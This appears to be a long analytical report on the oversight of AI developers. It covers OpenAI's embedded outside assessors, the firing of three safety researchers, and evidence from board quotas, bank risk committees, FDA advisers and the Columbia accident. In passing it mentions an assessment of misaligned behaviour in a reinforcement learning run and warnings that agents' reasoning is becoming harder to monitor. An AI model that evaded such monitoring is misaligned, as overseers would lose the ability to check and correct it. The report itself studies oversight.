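| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after redactions |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

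The assessors do have some protection against censorship. Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions limit its conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It is taking no payment from OpenAI, which makes it less dependent on the company's goodwill, although OpenAI had to approve the staff Transluce sent.

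OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, also allow it time to fix problems before the findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is less useful if the finding is that OpenAI shouldn't launch a model next week, because the launch could happen before the public learned of the objection.

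Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. Transluce's team has six weeks, starting in early December, while Apollo has six people for four months. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

As thezvi points out, none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, so they would probably miss a bypass.

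An employee could tell outside assessors about a skipped review, but not easily. If someone whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, which would help an assessor who has a question but not an employee who wants to report a skipped review without the company knowing.

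Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can take concerns to it directly. This may be the most useful term, even though it never produces a public document, because it gives the committee a source of information besides the executives. Still, six weeks of work on one set of tests is a small start. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which is to include information on how test results affect release decisions.

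### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). Wang's case involved an executive's email. The executive had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked for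 it to be removed once she no longer needed it. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, reported it within minutes.

In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak and colleagues denied leaking a story to the press about models that are harder to monitor. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

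OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* includes a statement in which the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also agreed that it should embed assessors and preserve monitoring. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that in April 2024 the company had dismissed two other researchers over alleged leaks.

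The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't said what information the three mishandled, but a company can have good legal reasons for keeping that private. The researchers describe their own conduct in the most favourable way, but their account is specific and would be easy to contradict if it were badly wrong. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers broke a rule that managers enforced more strictly against them because of who they were.

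SB 53 might partly protect them. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. METR isn't among those recipients. Korbak's internal warnings might qualify, and if he showed that they contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. The act also requires large developers to let these employees report concerns internally and anonymously, and to update directors on the reports at least quarterly.

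The effect on detection doesn't depend much on OpenAI's motives. An engineer who sees a colleague lose his job after working closely with METR, and can't tell which conversation was the mistake, will probably talk to METR less. The law protects her if she goes to the attorney general, but that is a much bigger step than mentioning a worry to an auditor over lunch. The letter requested clear rules on outside contacts, which would reduce her risk. OpenAI's November terms are clearer about contact with Apollo, but an employee who isn't on the approved list still can't raise a worry with Apollo without the company finding out.

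## Natural experiments on rules about who sits on boards

Comparing AI developers with and without strong safety committees can mislead, because developers largely choose their own committees. A fairer comparison is possible when a law forces some companies to change their directors but doesn't affect similar companies.

A rule about board membership may change who sits on the board without changing what the board decides. Changes in decisions are much harder to observe than changes in membership, which anyone can count. Norway's gender quota, for example, put many more women on boards, but economists still disagree about whether companies behaved differently afterwards.

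### Norway's threat and Spain's target

In March 2002 Norway's government proposed that women should hold roughly 40% of the shareholder-elected board seats at public limited companies, the legal form a company needs to list its shares in Oslo. Parliament passed the law in 2003, with a clause that would cancel the quota if companies complied voluntarily by 2005. Companies fell well short, and in December 2005 a new government put the quota into force, gave existing companies two years to comply, and made forced liquidation the ultimate penalty. *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited* (Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn, 2022) reports that every company still subject to the law had complied by April 2008.

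Spain's 2007 Equality Act set a similar goal but no penalty for missing it. The law called on large companies to give each sex at least 40% of board seats by 2015, and those that complied could get preference for government contracts. Gabaldon and Giménez (2017) counted ten women among 478 directors at 35 listed companies when the law began, and reported that companies still hadn't met the goal in 2016.

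| Place and date | Rule at the time | Women's share of board seats |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2001 | None | About 5% |
| Norway, December 2005 | Law passed but not yet in force | 15% |
| Norway, early 2008 | In force, with liquidation as the ultimate penalty | About 40% |
| Spain, 2007 | New target with no sanction | About 2% |
| Spain, 2016 | Deadline passed, still no sanction | Below 40% |

Researchers who studied the Spanish law concluded in an article for Catalyst, a nonprofit that promotes women in business, that it had "no discernible effect". Palá-Laguna and Esteban-Salvador were slightly more positive in *Gender Quota for Boards of Corporations in Spain*, finding few women on boards until 2013, when company reports began to show a change.

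The penalty probably explains much, but not all, of the difference between the two countries. Spain started with a lower share of women on its boards, and relatively few Spanish women worked as managers, so companies there may have had fewer obvious candidates.

Comparing Norway with itself over time is a better test because the country stays the same. Women's share of board seats rose roughly four times as fast per year after December 2005 as before. A general change in attitudes can't explain this, because women's share at Norway's large private companies, which the quota didn't cover, rose only from 8% in 2001 to 13% in 2013.

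However, even the early phase in Norway wasn't purely voluntary, because companies knew a law was coming. In the spring of 2002, soon after the government's proposal, 29% of the companies listed in Oslo moved closer to the quota at their annual meetings. Engineers might similarly fix a model because they expect a committee to reject it.

In December 2005 Norway also introduced a binding duty and a drastic penalty at the same time. On 1 December the prime minister said the penalty would probably be a fine, but eight days later the government chose liquidation. Norway never tried fines, which might have worked just as well.

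Companies could also avoid the quota by giving up the legal form it covered. Between 2002 and 2009, 156 unlisted companies outside finance became private companies for reasons they didn't state. Øyvind Bøhren and Siv Staubo argued in 2014 that many companies had converted to escape the quota. Eckbo and colleagues compared companies within each year and found no significant link between how many women a company still needed and whether it converted. They also found that listed companies left the exchange only through mergers, takeovers or bankruptcy. A company would lose a lot by giving up its stock market listing to avoid appointing two women.

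### California's unused fines

The obvious lesson from Norway and Spain is that a rule about boards needs a serious penalty. California's experience complicates it.

SB 826, a 2018 California law, required public companies based in the state to have at least one woman on the board by the end of 2019. Boards of six or more needed three women by the end of 2021, according to LexBlog. The California secretary of state could fine a company $100,000 for a first violation and $300,000 for each later one, but the law didn't require anyone to impose these fines.

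Betsy Bogart, the official who oversaw California's quota law for women on boards, testified in December 2021 that her office had imposed no penalties and had no plans to, according to the Daily Journal's *Women on boards quota law is voluntary, state official testifies* (2021). Asked whether the office would ever enforce the law, she replied, "I can't tell you if we'll never do it" (West Hawaii Today, 2021). In July 2022 a Los Angeles court barred the state from spending money on the law, and the Secretary of State stopped collecting data under it.

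Californian companies still added women to their boards. When legislators wrote the bill, a quarter of the Californian companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, had no women on their boards. By around the time of the trial, only 12 of the state's 750 public companies had none, according to Mintz's *California Law Puts More Women in Corporate Board Seats*. The two figures cover slightly different groups of companies. In September 2021, women held more than 30% of board seats in California, compared with 26% nationally.

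Bogart's testimony came two years after the first deadline, so companies may have feared the fines at first. But $100,000 is a small sum for most public companies, so fear of fines can't have been the main reason they complied. Publicity probably mattered more, since the law required the secretary of state to publish how many companies complied. Mintz also credits pressure from large investors, governance campaigners and regulators. Companies in other states faced some of that pressure too, so it is hard to say how much of the change in California the law caused.

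The number of women required may also matter. A board can meet a requirement for one woman by adding a seat, without removing anyone. Finding three is harder. In autumn 2021, about 40% of California's largest companies still needed more women to meet the second requirement, which had a deadline at the end of the year.

A weak penalty can therefore be enough when compliance costs little, outsiders can check it, and investors or customers care about the result. Some rules for AI developers meet these conditions, such as a requirement to publish a safety framework. But delaying a leading model costs far more than adding a board seat, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer skipped a review. California's $1 million cap on fines under SB 53 may therefore be high enough to make developers publish frameworks but too low to make them delay a profitable model.

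### The dispute over company value in Norway

Researchers have mostly looked at company values to find out whether Norway's new boards made different decisions. If the new directors made worse decisions, or investors expected them to, those values should have fallen.

Ahern and Dittmar (2012), in *The Changing of the Boards*, concluded that they fell by a lot. Part of their evidence came from share prices around Friday 22 February 2002, when the trade minister, Ansgar Gabrielsen, surprised investors by telling a newspaper that he supported a quota. Ahern and Dittmar compared the returns of 94 companies listed in Oslo over five trading days with those of American companies in the same industries. The Norwegian shares did 2.6% worse on average. Companies with all-male boards did 3.5 percentage points worse than companies that already had a woman director. Ahern and Dittmar calculated that chance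 alone would very rarely produce results this large.

From 2003 to 2009, they also tracked each company's Tobin's Q, its market value relative to the value of its assets. Because companies that appointed women early may have differed in other ways from those that waited, Ahern and Dittmar used the share of women on each board in 2002 to predict how much the law would force that board to change. Value fell more at companies where the predicted change was larger. They estimated that raising women's share of seats by ten percentage points lowered Q by about 0.19, and that companies with all-male boards at the start lost more than 20% of their value.

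Eckbo and colleagues reanalysed both results and found that neither held up. Their simplest objection is that Ahern and Dittmar's five-day window contained two conflicting pieces of news, because Gabrielsen withdrew his support on Saturday 23 February, the day after his interview. The shares barely reacted on the Friday and fell 2% on the Monday, after investors had learned that a quota was *less* likely. Read literally, the fall would mean that investors had wanted the quota.

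But the fall probably doesn't mean anything, because shares tend to rise and fall together. If bad economic news arrives on a Monday, most of the 94 companies will drop, and a test that treats each drop as separate evidence will be far too confident. The test understates the real margin of error by a factor of

√(1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of companies and ρ is the average correlation between their returns. With 94 companies and a typical correlation of 0.1, the real margin of error is 3.2 times as large as the test suggests. Eckbo and colleagues corrected for this using the 79 companies with enough trading data, and the average fall of 2.2% was no longer distinguishable from chance.

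They then examined five announcements between 2002 and 2005 that made the quota more likely. Only one coincided with a significant change in share prices, a rise on 8 March 2002. Parliament approved a huge gas project in the Barents Sea that day. The quota didn't cover foreign oil companies listed in Oslo, but their shares rose by a similar amount.

The long-run estimate has a different flaw. Ahern and Dittmar's method requires that the share of women directors in 2002 affected later company value only through the changes the law forced. But larger companies had more women directors in 2002, and size affects value directly. When Eckbo and colleagues replaced the share of women with the company's sales in 2002, they got a similar result, which suggests that the original estimate partly reflected company size.

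The drop in value also appeared only in 2008, during the financial crisis, which suggests that the quota did not cause it. Five companies in the sample were under government control, which gave them easier access to money in the crisis, and four of the five had already met the quota in 2002. Without those five, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also shrank by almost two thirds and lost its significance when Eckbo and colleagues measured board composition as of 2001, before companies began reacting to the proposal.

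This is a strong case against the claim that the quota cost companies 20% of their value, but weaker support for the conclusion Eckbo and colleagues prefer, that it cost almost nothing. If their test can't distinguish a 2.2% fall from chance, it could miss a real effect of that size in either direction.

### Whether the new boards laid off fewer workers

David Matsa and Amalia Miller looked more directly at decisions in a 2013 study of Norway. They reported that listed companies under the quota laid off fewer workers than similar companies it didn't cover. The listed companies' annual profits, as a share of assets, also fell by 2.7 percentage points relative to private companies, which Matsa and Miller attributed to the cost of keeping more workers.

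Eckbo and colleagues studied 409 public limited companies and 1,687 large private ones and found a similar fall in profits for the same years, 2003 to 2009. When they extended the period to 2013, the average effect was no longer significant, and the only bad year was 2008. They suspect the financial crisis hit the two kinds of company differently. Miller answered in 2018 that the pattern also fits her explanation, because a company that keeps its workers through a recession earns less at first and recovers faster later.

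Her answer is reasonable, and the objection about profits doesn't show that the finding about layoffs was wrong. But publicly traded companies may have treated their workers differently in a crisis regardless of who sat on their boards. The study is therefore suggestive evidence, though far from proof, that a change of directors can change a decision.

A finding that the quota had no effect on decisions would be weak evidence against safety committees. Shareholders elected the new Norwegian directors, and in the average listed company one shareholder owned 35% of the stock. Such an owner had to choose women for some seats but could still choose women who agreed with him. A law that fixes one characteristic of directors still lets the owner select on all the others, including willingness to say no.

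### Outside directors and the cost of learning about a company

In the early 2000s, after accounting scandals such as Enron's, new American rules on board independence forced some companies to add outside directors, who don't work for the company. Other companies already had enough. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used this difference to estimate how outside directors affect a company's performance. Because the rules forced the change, the estimates largely avoid the problem that struggling companies may choose different boards from successful ones.

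Companies that added outsiders performed better when an outsider could easily learn about the company, and worse when this was hard. In an earlier draft, Duchin and colleagues suggest that this is because a well-informed outsider can keep managers in check, while a poorly informed one may push the company into unprofitable choices.

This finding could explain why other research on outside directors had found little or no effect. If outsiders raise performance by 2% at half of companies and lower it by 2% at the other half (to use invented figures), the average effect is zero, even though the directors affect performance at every company.

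But the American rules are a messier experiment than Norway's quota. As Eckbo and colleagues point out, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also introduced expensive internal controls and stricter duties for directors. Companies that had to add outsiders may have had weaker governance in general, so the rest of the law may have required more changes from them too. It is less obvious why these other changes would help companies that are easy to understand and hurt those that aren't, so the contrast between the two groups is more convincing than an average effect would be.

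AI developers are probably hard to learn about, since even an expert may need weeks to judge their test results. The finding therefore fits the theoretical prediction that formal power and independence achieve little without information. It also suggests that direct reports from outside assessors, such as Transluce's to OpenAI's safety committee, are useful.

But the warning about badly informed outsiders applies less clearly to safety. Duchin and colleagues measured company performance, which may fall when a director blocks a profitable but dangerous product. Some decisions that hurt performance could therefore have been good for everyone else. An uninformed safety committee might also approve everything, which would leave profits untouched and the danger in place.

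### German worker directors and the August 1994 cutoff

Germany long required stock corporations to give a third of their supervisory board seats to workers' representatives. In August 1994 it abolished this requirement for corporations founded from then on but kept it for existing ones. Two otherwise similar companies, one founded in June 1994 and the other in October, could therefore have different boards for years afterwards.

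Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared corporations founded shortly before the August 1994 cutoff with those founded shortly after it. The founding date might matter for other reasons, such as the state of the economy that year. To check, they made the same comparison for limited liability companies, whose rules didn't change then. If limited liability companies founded before and after the cutoff had differed in the same way, worker directors couldn't have been the cause.

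In a summary for the Cato Institute, Jäger and colleagues estimated that having workers on the board raised wages by between 0.4% and 2.3%, depending on the method, but they could not reliably distinguish the effect from zero. A small benefit remains possible, since workers would notice a 2.3% raise. They also found no effect on pay inequality within companies or on workers' share of income, even at companies with unusual freedom to set wages.

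Jäger and colleagues found that worker directors, if anything, increased investment. This contradicts a standard theory, which predicts that owners will invest less when workers have power because workers can demand a share of the returns once the machines are in place. In the 2019 version of the study, they found no clear effect on profitability and suggested that worker directors may bargain over investment, or that regular meetings between workers and owners may improve communication.

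The small effect on wages is weak evidence about vetoes, because worker directors with a third of the seats can't block anything. On a board of six, two worker directors who oppose a pay freeze lose by four votes to two. They can argue, ask for documents and tell their colleagues what they have learned, but the other four can ignore them. If any pay freeze needed the approval of those two directors, the other four would have to offer them something to get it.

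The finding on investment is more encouraging for members in a minority. If it is right, directors who can't win a vote may still influence a decision by bringing information or by making agreements easier to keep. A single sceptic on a safety committee, such as Paul Christiano at OpenAI, might have this kind of influence even if the other members could outvote him.

### Applying the results to safety committees

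The three groups of directors differ from a safety committee in who chose them and what they could stop.

| New directors | Who elected them | Could they block a decision? | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women on Norwegian boards | Shareholders | Not on their own (usually two seats of five) | Share prices, company value, profits, layoffs |
| Outside directors in the US | Shareholders | Only with a majority | Company performance |
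| German worker directors | Workers | Not on their own (a third of seats) | Wages, investment, profits |

None of these laws gave the power to stop a decision to a body that the owners didn't choose. The German directors answered to someone other than the owners but had too few votes to block a decision. American outside directors could sometimes have enough votes, but shareholders elected them. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release. Small effects in Norway or Germany therefore don't show that a real veto would fail, or give any reason to think it would work.

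The results on compliance apply better to OpenAI. Delaware's conditions for the company include rules about who can sit on which body, such as one that keeps the committee's chair off the company's board. Evidence from Norway and California suggests that companies usually obey rules like these, since anyone can count directors and companies gain little by breaking them. OpenAI's compliance would show that a membership requirement works, but the evidence from other countries gives little reason to expect its release decisions to change.

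Market value is an especially poor measure of whether a safety veto works. If a company's next model had a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would halve the company's value, a committee that removed this danger would raise the company's expected value by 0.5%. The corrected test on Norwegian shares couldn't distinguish a fall of 2.2% from chance, so it would almost certainly miss a benefit this small. Shareholders also don't bear most of the harm a disaster would do to other people, so the committee could be well worth having even if the share price fell when the company announced it.

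## Stop powers, risk committees and inspections in other industries

Drug companies, NASA, banks and factories all work with people whose job is to object when something looks too dangerous. The evidence on whether these people make a difference is better than the evidence for AI developers, but it is mixed. Californian workplaces that received a random safety inspection had about 9% fewer injuries than similar workplaces that didn't. Banks that had to set up a risk committee under a 2010 US law did not become measurably less risky.

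### Committees that watch drug trials

A clinical trial's data monitoring committee may be the closest match to an AI developer's safety committee. It is a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who examine the results while the trial is still running. If the drug seems to be hurting people, the committee can recommend that the sponsor, usually a drug company, stop the trial, but the sponsor makes the final decision.

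A sponsor would find that advice hard to ignore, since it would have to explain itself to regulators, and perhaps to a court, if more patients died. In December 2006 Pfizer stopped a large trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, after the trial's monitoring committee found more deaths among patients taking it, and then abandoned the drug. A committee without a formal veto can evidently prompt a very expensive decision, although Pfizer might have stopped anyway if its own staff had seen the figures.

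In most large drug trials, the patients, their doctors and the sponsor don't know who is getting the drug until the trial ends, but the monitoring committee can find out, so it knows more than the sponsor's executives. An AI developer's safety committee knows less than the executives, because their own staff run most of the tests and brief the committee. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a monitoring committee has a good deal of real authority without formal authority, while an AI safety committee may have formal authority without much real authority.

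Monitoring committees also follow rules that the trial's designers wrote before any results came in. They need these rules because each extra check of the data raises the chance of a false alarm. A committee that applies the usual 5% significance test five times during a trial has about a 14% chance of finding a difference that isn't real, so the rules require stronger evidence at each check.

AI developers can mistakenly approve an unsafe model because they can keep adjusting and retesting it until it passes. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing each attempt and the adjustments make no real difference. The chance that it passes at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A committee that sees only the passing result will probably approve the model, but if it also sees any failed attempts, it can ask why they failed.

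### How often the FDA follows its advisers

No company can sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so the agency has a full veto. Before deciding, it often asks a committee of outside experts for a non-binding vote on the drug.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared advisory committee votes with the FDA's later decisions. It covered 376 of the 404 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015, according to RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*. The FDA departed from its advisers' recommendation 22% of the time, and was stricter than they were in three quarters of those cases. That makes roughly 62 stricter decisions and 21 more lenient ones.

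The study covered nearly every vote, so sampling error matters less than how to interpret the 22% rate of disagreement. The FDA and its advisers look at much the same evidence, so they would often agree even if the agency never read the advice. Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds* reports that the agency was less likely to depart from a unanimous panel. Unanimity could persuade officials, or panels could be unanimous when the answer is obvious. A record of what FDA staff intended before each vote would help separate these explanations, as dated launch plans would at OpenAI.

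A later study seems to contradict the finding that the FDA is usually stricter than its advisory committees. Daval and colleagues examined 409 committee meetings on drugs held between 2010 and 2021. RAPS's *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations* quotes them as finding that the agency approved drugs after a negative vote more often than it refused them after a positive one.

Both findings could be right if one is based on the number of decisions and the other on rates. Imagine that advisers favour 80 of 100 drugs, and the FDA refuses 12 of those 80 (15%) and approves 5 of the 20 that the advisers opposed (25%). The FDA is stricter than its advisers in 12 of the 17 disagreements, yet it is more likely to overrule a negative vote than a positive one. The length of follow-up may also matter. Daval and colleagues tracked decisions until November 2022, so a drug that the FDA first refused could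 count as an approval if the FDA approved it after the company submitted more data.

For a safety veto, the more useful figure is how often the decision-maker overrules a "no". In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after its advisers had voted almost unanimously against recommending approval. The FDA makes no money from selling drugs. OpenAI's chief executive, who can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, has much more to gain from saying yes, so he would probably overrule a "no" more often than the FDA does.

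The FDA also decides which drugs its advisory committees review. Over a decade, it referred fewer of the drugs it approved to them. RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval* reports that researchers asked whether the agency has stable, transparent criteria for referral. OpenAI's safety committee has the same weakness if management decides which releases it is told about.

### Columbia and the case for an independent authority

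The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, engineers asked three times during the flight for images of the wing, but managers never obtained any. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe.

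Columbia was already in orbit by then, so a launch veto couldn't have helped the engineers. The better opportunity to use one came in October 2002, when foam from another shuttle's tank struck part of its booster. Managers chose not to classify the strike as an anomaly they had to resolve before the next flight. They were also working towards a February 2004 deadline for a section of the International Space Station, and a long investigation of the foam would have made it harder to meet.

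The accident board recommended taking this kind of decision away from the shuttle's managers. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, told Warwick of Flight International, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The recommendation, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, called for a new technical authority that would decide what counts as an anomalous event, have the sole power to waive technical standards and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund the authority, and NASA quotes the board as insisting that it have no responsibility for "schedule or program cost".

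Requiring someone outside the programme to verify that the shuttle is ready before it can launch goes much further than letting a committee object. A similar rule for AI developers would also take away the kind of choice OpenAI's managers made when they classified GPT-4.1 themselves.

The Columbia report is good evidence about how concerns can get lost, but it can't show that the remedy works. Investigators who know that a disaster happened will find warnings, and they rarely examine the equally worrying warnings that weren't followed by a disaster. NASA created technical authorities, and the shuttle flew 22 more times without another loss before it retired in 2011. But NASA had lost two shuttles in the previous 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 68%, so the later record is weak evidence that flying became safer. Any improvement could also have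 come from NASA's redesign of the part of the tank that shed the foam.

Warwick also quotes the board's view that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone couldn't keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. The board saw similarities between the Columbia accident and the Challenger disaster of 1986, after which NASA had also promised to change. If OpenAI's restraint after the Hugging Face breach fades in the same way, a formal stop power could matter more in 2029 than it does now.

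### Banks with stronger risk managers

Banks offer larger samples. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, many people blamed banks' risk managers for failing to restrain traders whose bonuses depended on taking risks. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) tested whether banks with more powerful risk managers took less risk.

They scored 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets, on an index with six components. Four measured whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two measured whether an independent member of the board's risk committee had worked in finance and whether the committee met more often than average. A risk officer who earns nearly as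 much as the chief executive probably has influence, although high pay isn't the same as power.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's risk by the average fall in its shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For a typical bank between 1995 and 2010, that fall was 4.7%. An index score one standard deviation higher was associated with a fall 5.4% to 13.2% smaller, depending on the method, or about 4.1% to 4.4% instead of 4.7%. These estimates were statistically significant.

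Cautious banks, like cautious AI developers, may choose stronger safeguards, and Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence that they do. Banks that suffered badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management afterwards than other banks and didn't improve it any faster. This suggests that banks have lasting cultures that shape both their risks and their controls.

The link still held when each bank was compared with itself over time, which rules out cultural differences that don't change. But a bank that has a scare might cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year, producing the link even if the promotion had no effect on risk. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's later score from how much *other* banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, which a scare at one bank shouldn't affect.

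The method works only if changes at similar banks affect a bank's risk solely through its own risk management. I doubt this is quite true, because banks of similar size share regulators, customers and markets. The prediction was also only moderately strong in the main test. Its F-statistic, which measures how well the prediction works, was 9.24, and researchers usually want at least 10. Ellul and Yerramilli argue only that changing attitudes to risk can't be the whole explanation, and they accept that these changes are probably part of it.

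It is also unclear which part of the index matters, so a legislator who wanted to copy the safest banks wouldn't know what to require. When Ellul and Yerramilli replaced the index with separate measures of the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight, and compared each bank with itself over time, neither measure had a significant link to risk.

### Banks that the law forced to act

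In July 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Regulators later required those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer. Each risk committee had to have an independent chair and meet at least once a quarter.

Many banks already met these requirements. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used this to compare 14 banks that had to create a committee with 38 that had one when the law passed. They estimated the effect as

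(change in risk at the 14 banks) − (change in risk at the 38 banks)

The subtraction matters because risk fell everywhere after the crisis. If it fell by 40% in both groups, the new committees probably didn't cause the drop. Dodd-Frank also imposed stress tests and limits on trading, but these applied to both groups, so the subtraction should remove most of their effect.

Risk fell slightly more at the banks that already had committees, but the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance. Balasubramanyan and colleagues then compared banks on either side of the $10 billion line, from $3 billion to $17 billion, and again found no significant effect, though the estimates leaned towards lower risk.

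Surprisingly, banks that had to appoint a risk officer became more volatile relative to the others, by 23% of the typical bank's volatility. But only four banks were in this position, and the effect was no longer significant once Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out the crisis years of 2008 and 2009. This is too little evidence to conclude that risk officers make banks riskier.

The comparison could also hide a benefit from the new committees, because banks that already had a committee or a risk officer became riskier during the crisis than those that didn't, so their risk had further to fall once it ended. An updated version of the research, with data up to 2018, tried 120 combinations of methods and risk measures. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher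 in 14% and not significantly different in the rest. These tests aren't independent, since they reuse the same few banks. They still make a large reduction in risk unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

### Why choosing a committee differs from having to have one

Ellul and Yerramilli may be right that strong risk managers reduce risk, even if Balasubramanyan and colleagues are right that the law didn't. Suppose a committee reduces risk by 10% at a complicated bank and does nothing at a simple one. Complicated banks see the benefit and set up committees voluntarily, so the law affects only the simple banks. Even a perfect study of the law would then find no effect, although committees work at the banks that chose them. Balasubramanyan and colleagues say they can't tell whether a bank becomes safer when it chooses to have a committee.

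The two studies also measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli's index covers rank, pay, experience and activity, while Dodd-Frank mostly requires a committee or an officer to exist. Every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, under their broad definition, but the crisis still happened. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out that JPMorgan had both a risk committee and a risk officer when it lost $6 billion on a trading strategy in 2012. That loss shows that having both isn't enough, though they may have prevented other losses.

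A third possibility is that a good committee doesn't reduce risk. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, argue that a committee can be valuable because it helps directors understand the risks they are taking. Directors who trust their information may then take more risk. The sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, found that banks used more risky derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. They suggested that having an expert in charge of safety made everyone else feel free to be less careful.

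One risk of requiring safety committees at AI developers is that an executive who would have hesitated over a launch may stop hesitating once safety is the committee's job. This does little harm if the committee is well informed and can refuse the launch. But if it gets the test results the night before, it can't do much to replace the executive's caution.

Bank risk committees also differ from OpenAI's in that they oversee policies and limits and generally don't approve individual trades. The Dodd-Frank results are therefore much better evidence about requiring a company to have a safety body than about giving that body the power to stop something.

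### Random inspections of Californian workplaces

The studies of banks had to work around the lack of random assignment, but California's workplace safety agency randomly chooses some of the workplaces it inspects, which makes those inspections close to an experiment. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency had picked with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but didn't.

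Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or the chance of staying in business. Injuries at any one workplace vary a lot from year to year, and each group had about 400 workplaces, so the true reduction could be well below or above 9%. But any differences between the groups beforehand would be mainly due to chance, which is not true of any comparison of AI developers.

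The fall in compensation costs makes it less likely that employers hid injuries after a visit instead of preventing them, because a badly hurt worker has a strong reason to file a claim whatever the employer wants.

The 9% probably understates the total effect of enforcement, because it measures only the added effect of a visit. Workplaces in the comparison group knew that an inspector could turn up, so they also had some reason to follow the rules. The study can't separate the effect of the inspector's fines from that of the inspector's advice. If most of the benefit came from an expert pointing out hazards such as an unguarded machine, larger fines wouldn't add much.

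### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care, a code of conduct for its members, because the public had come to distrust the industry (Lenox 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). The code initially had no outside inspectors and no penalties for members who ignored it, whereas the rules behind the California inspections had both.

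*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether members of the Responsible Care program behaved better than other chemical companies. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that he and King had looked at 1,500 companies and accounted for differences in plant size and products. Members reduced their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole.

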